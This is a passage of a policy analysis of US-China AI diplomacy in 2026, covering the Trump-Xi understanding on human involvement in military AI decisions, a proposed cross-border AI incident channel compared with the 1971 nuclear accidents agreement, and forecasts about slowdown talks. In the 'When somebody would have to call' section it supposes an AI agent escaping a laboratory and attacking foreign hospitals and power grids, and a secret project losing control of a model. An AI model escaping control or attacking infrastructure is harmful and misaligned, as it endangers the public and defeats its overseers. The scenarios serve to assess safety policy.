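Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

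The understanding Bessent described covers many military decisions, while Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covered only one. But its wording is weaker, because it refers to human *involvement* rather than human *control*. Suppose a general approves an air campaign and an AI system then picks a thousand targets. A human was involved in the operation but chose none of the targets. Bessent's first sentence, about "any" military decision, might forbid this, while his second, about major actions, might allow it. AsiaOne's report mentions no written text that would settle the question.

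The incentives also differ. Neither country wants a computer to start a nuclear war by mistake, so each has a reason to keep humans in charge of that decision, whatever the other does. In a fast drone battle, however, the side that waits for human approval may lose, so each military could gain by removing the human while its opponent kept one. This is again a prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders would find cheating very hard to prove, because the same weapon can work with or without a person approving each shot.

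It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue, but the report of his remarks afterwards covers the military understanding, chips and trade without mentioning a session. The presidents may have discussed AI themselves instead. If no session took place, the governments missed their only dated commitment on AI.

Washington did not offer chips in exchange for any of this. The Commerce Department's rule on rented chips took effect on the day the presidents met. Bessent also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The talks continued despite the new restrictions, which suggests that a modest dialogue is possible while the two countries compete over chips. A larger agreement would probably have to address chips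 directly. The two presidents expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### When somebody would have to call

For accidents that cross the border, the incident channel could work without penalties. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and starts breaking into Chinese hospitals and power companies. Engineers in Beijing see an attack coming from American addresses and can't tell whether it is an accident or an act of war. A quick message from Washington could explain what happened, describe how to recognise the agent and ask for help in stopping it. Washington would want to send this message even if no treaty required it, because China might otherwise retaliate.

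The channel would work much less well for accidents whose effects stay within one country. If a secret Chinese project briefly lost control of a powerful model, Beijing would gain nothing by reporting it, because the report would reveal both the project and its weaknesses. The channel therefore offers little protection against a secret advance, even though an accident in a secret project is among the things other countries would most want to know about.

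Officials need to know when to call, even about accidents that cross the border. Berkowitz writes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what notice each government would give. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed a similar question in a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents.

| | Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a message | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon | Not announced |
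| How soon | Immediately | Not announced |
| Warnings in advance | Planned missile launches beyond a country's territory towards the other country | Not announced |
| Duty to limit the damage | The weapon's owner must try to make it harmless or destroy it | Not announced |
| Inspection or penalties | None | None announced |

The comparison suggests that the channel's lack of a reporting threshold is a more serious weakness than its lack of inspection and penalties, since the 1971 agreement had neither of those. AI companies deal with small failures constantly, and if the channel carried all of them, the people receiving the reports would soon stop paying attention. A channel reserved for catastrophes might not be used until it was too late to help. The governments could start with a few clear cases, such as a model running on foreign computers without its developer's permission.

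An agent can spread within minutes, so somebody has to be on duty who can understand a technical warning and has the authority to act on it. Neither government has announced who that would be. Even with a line in place, a government may not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The governments also depend on companies to tell them about incidents. California's AI law generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state, but 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. An escaped agent could do most of its damage in less time than that. An alert system between the two countries would need a rule requiring companies to call their own government within an hour or so, and a decision about how much of a company's information the other country may see.

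A slowdown agreement would also need inspections and a credible response to cheating. Between July and November, the governments announced nothing that begins work on either. Plan A and MIRI's treaty have no official counterpart, and the governments have not said that they discussed one.

### How the forecasts turned out

The Atlantic Council warned against counting on Trump and Xi to slow down AI, and the two leaders did not slow it down. The autumn's results look much like what MacCarthy and Schonander recommended in July, with talks about safety methods and no bargaining over open models or chips. Loke and Casper proposed a working group on open weights, but it has no official equivalent so far. The APEC ministers endorsed open models in general terms, and the September announcements did not mention open models.

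People who expected slight progress were also right. The Associated Press reported no major breakthroughs at the September summit, but several analysts told it that the small steps were worthwhile. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" through regular meetings between officials. Two months later, the November session was in doubt and that effort had so far produced little on AI.

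The forecasts were right about what the presidents would do, but this is weak evidence about why they did it. Neither government is known to have proposed a limit on the pace of AI, so neither had to refuse one. We therefore did not learn that autumn whether a slowdown would be stable or whether inspectors could verify it. There is, however, evidence against blaming the failure on China alone. Beijing dismissed the American companies' proposal, but the American president had his own objection to new limits, and when his government had the chance to act in September, it asked its companies for audits without limiting their pace.
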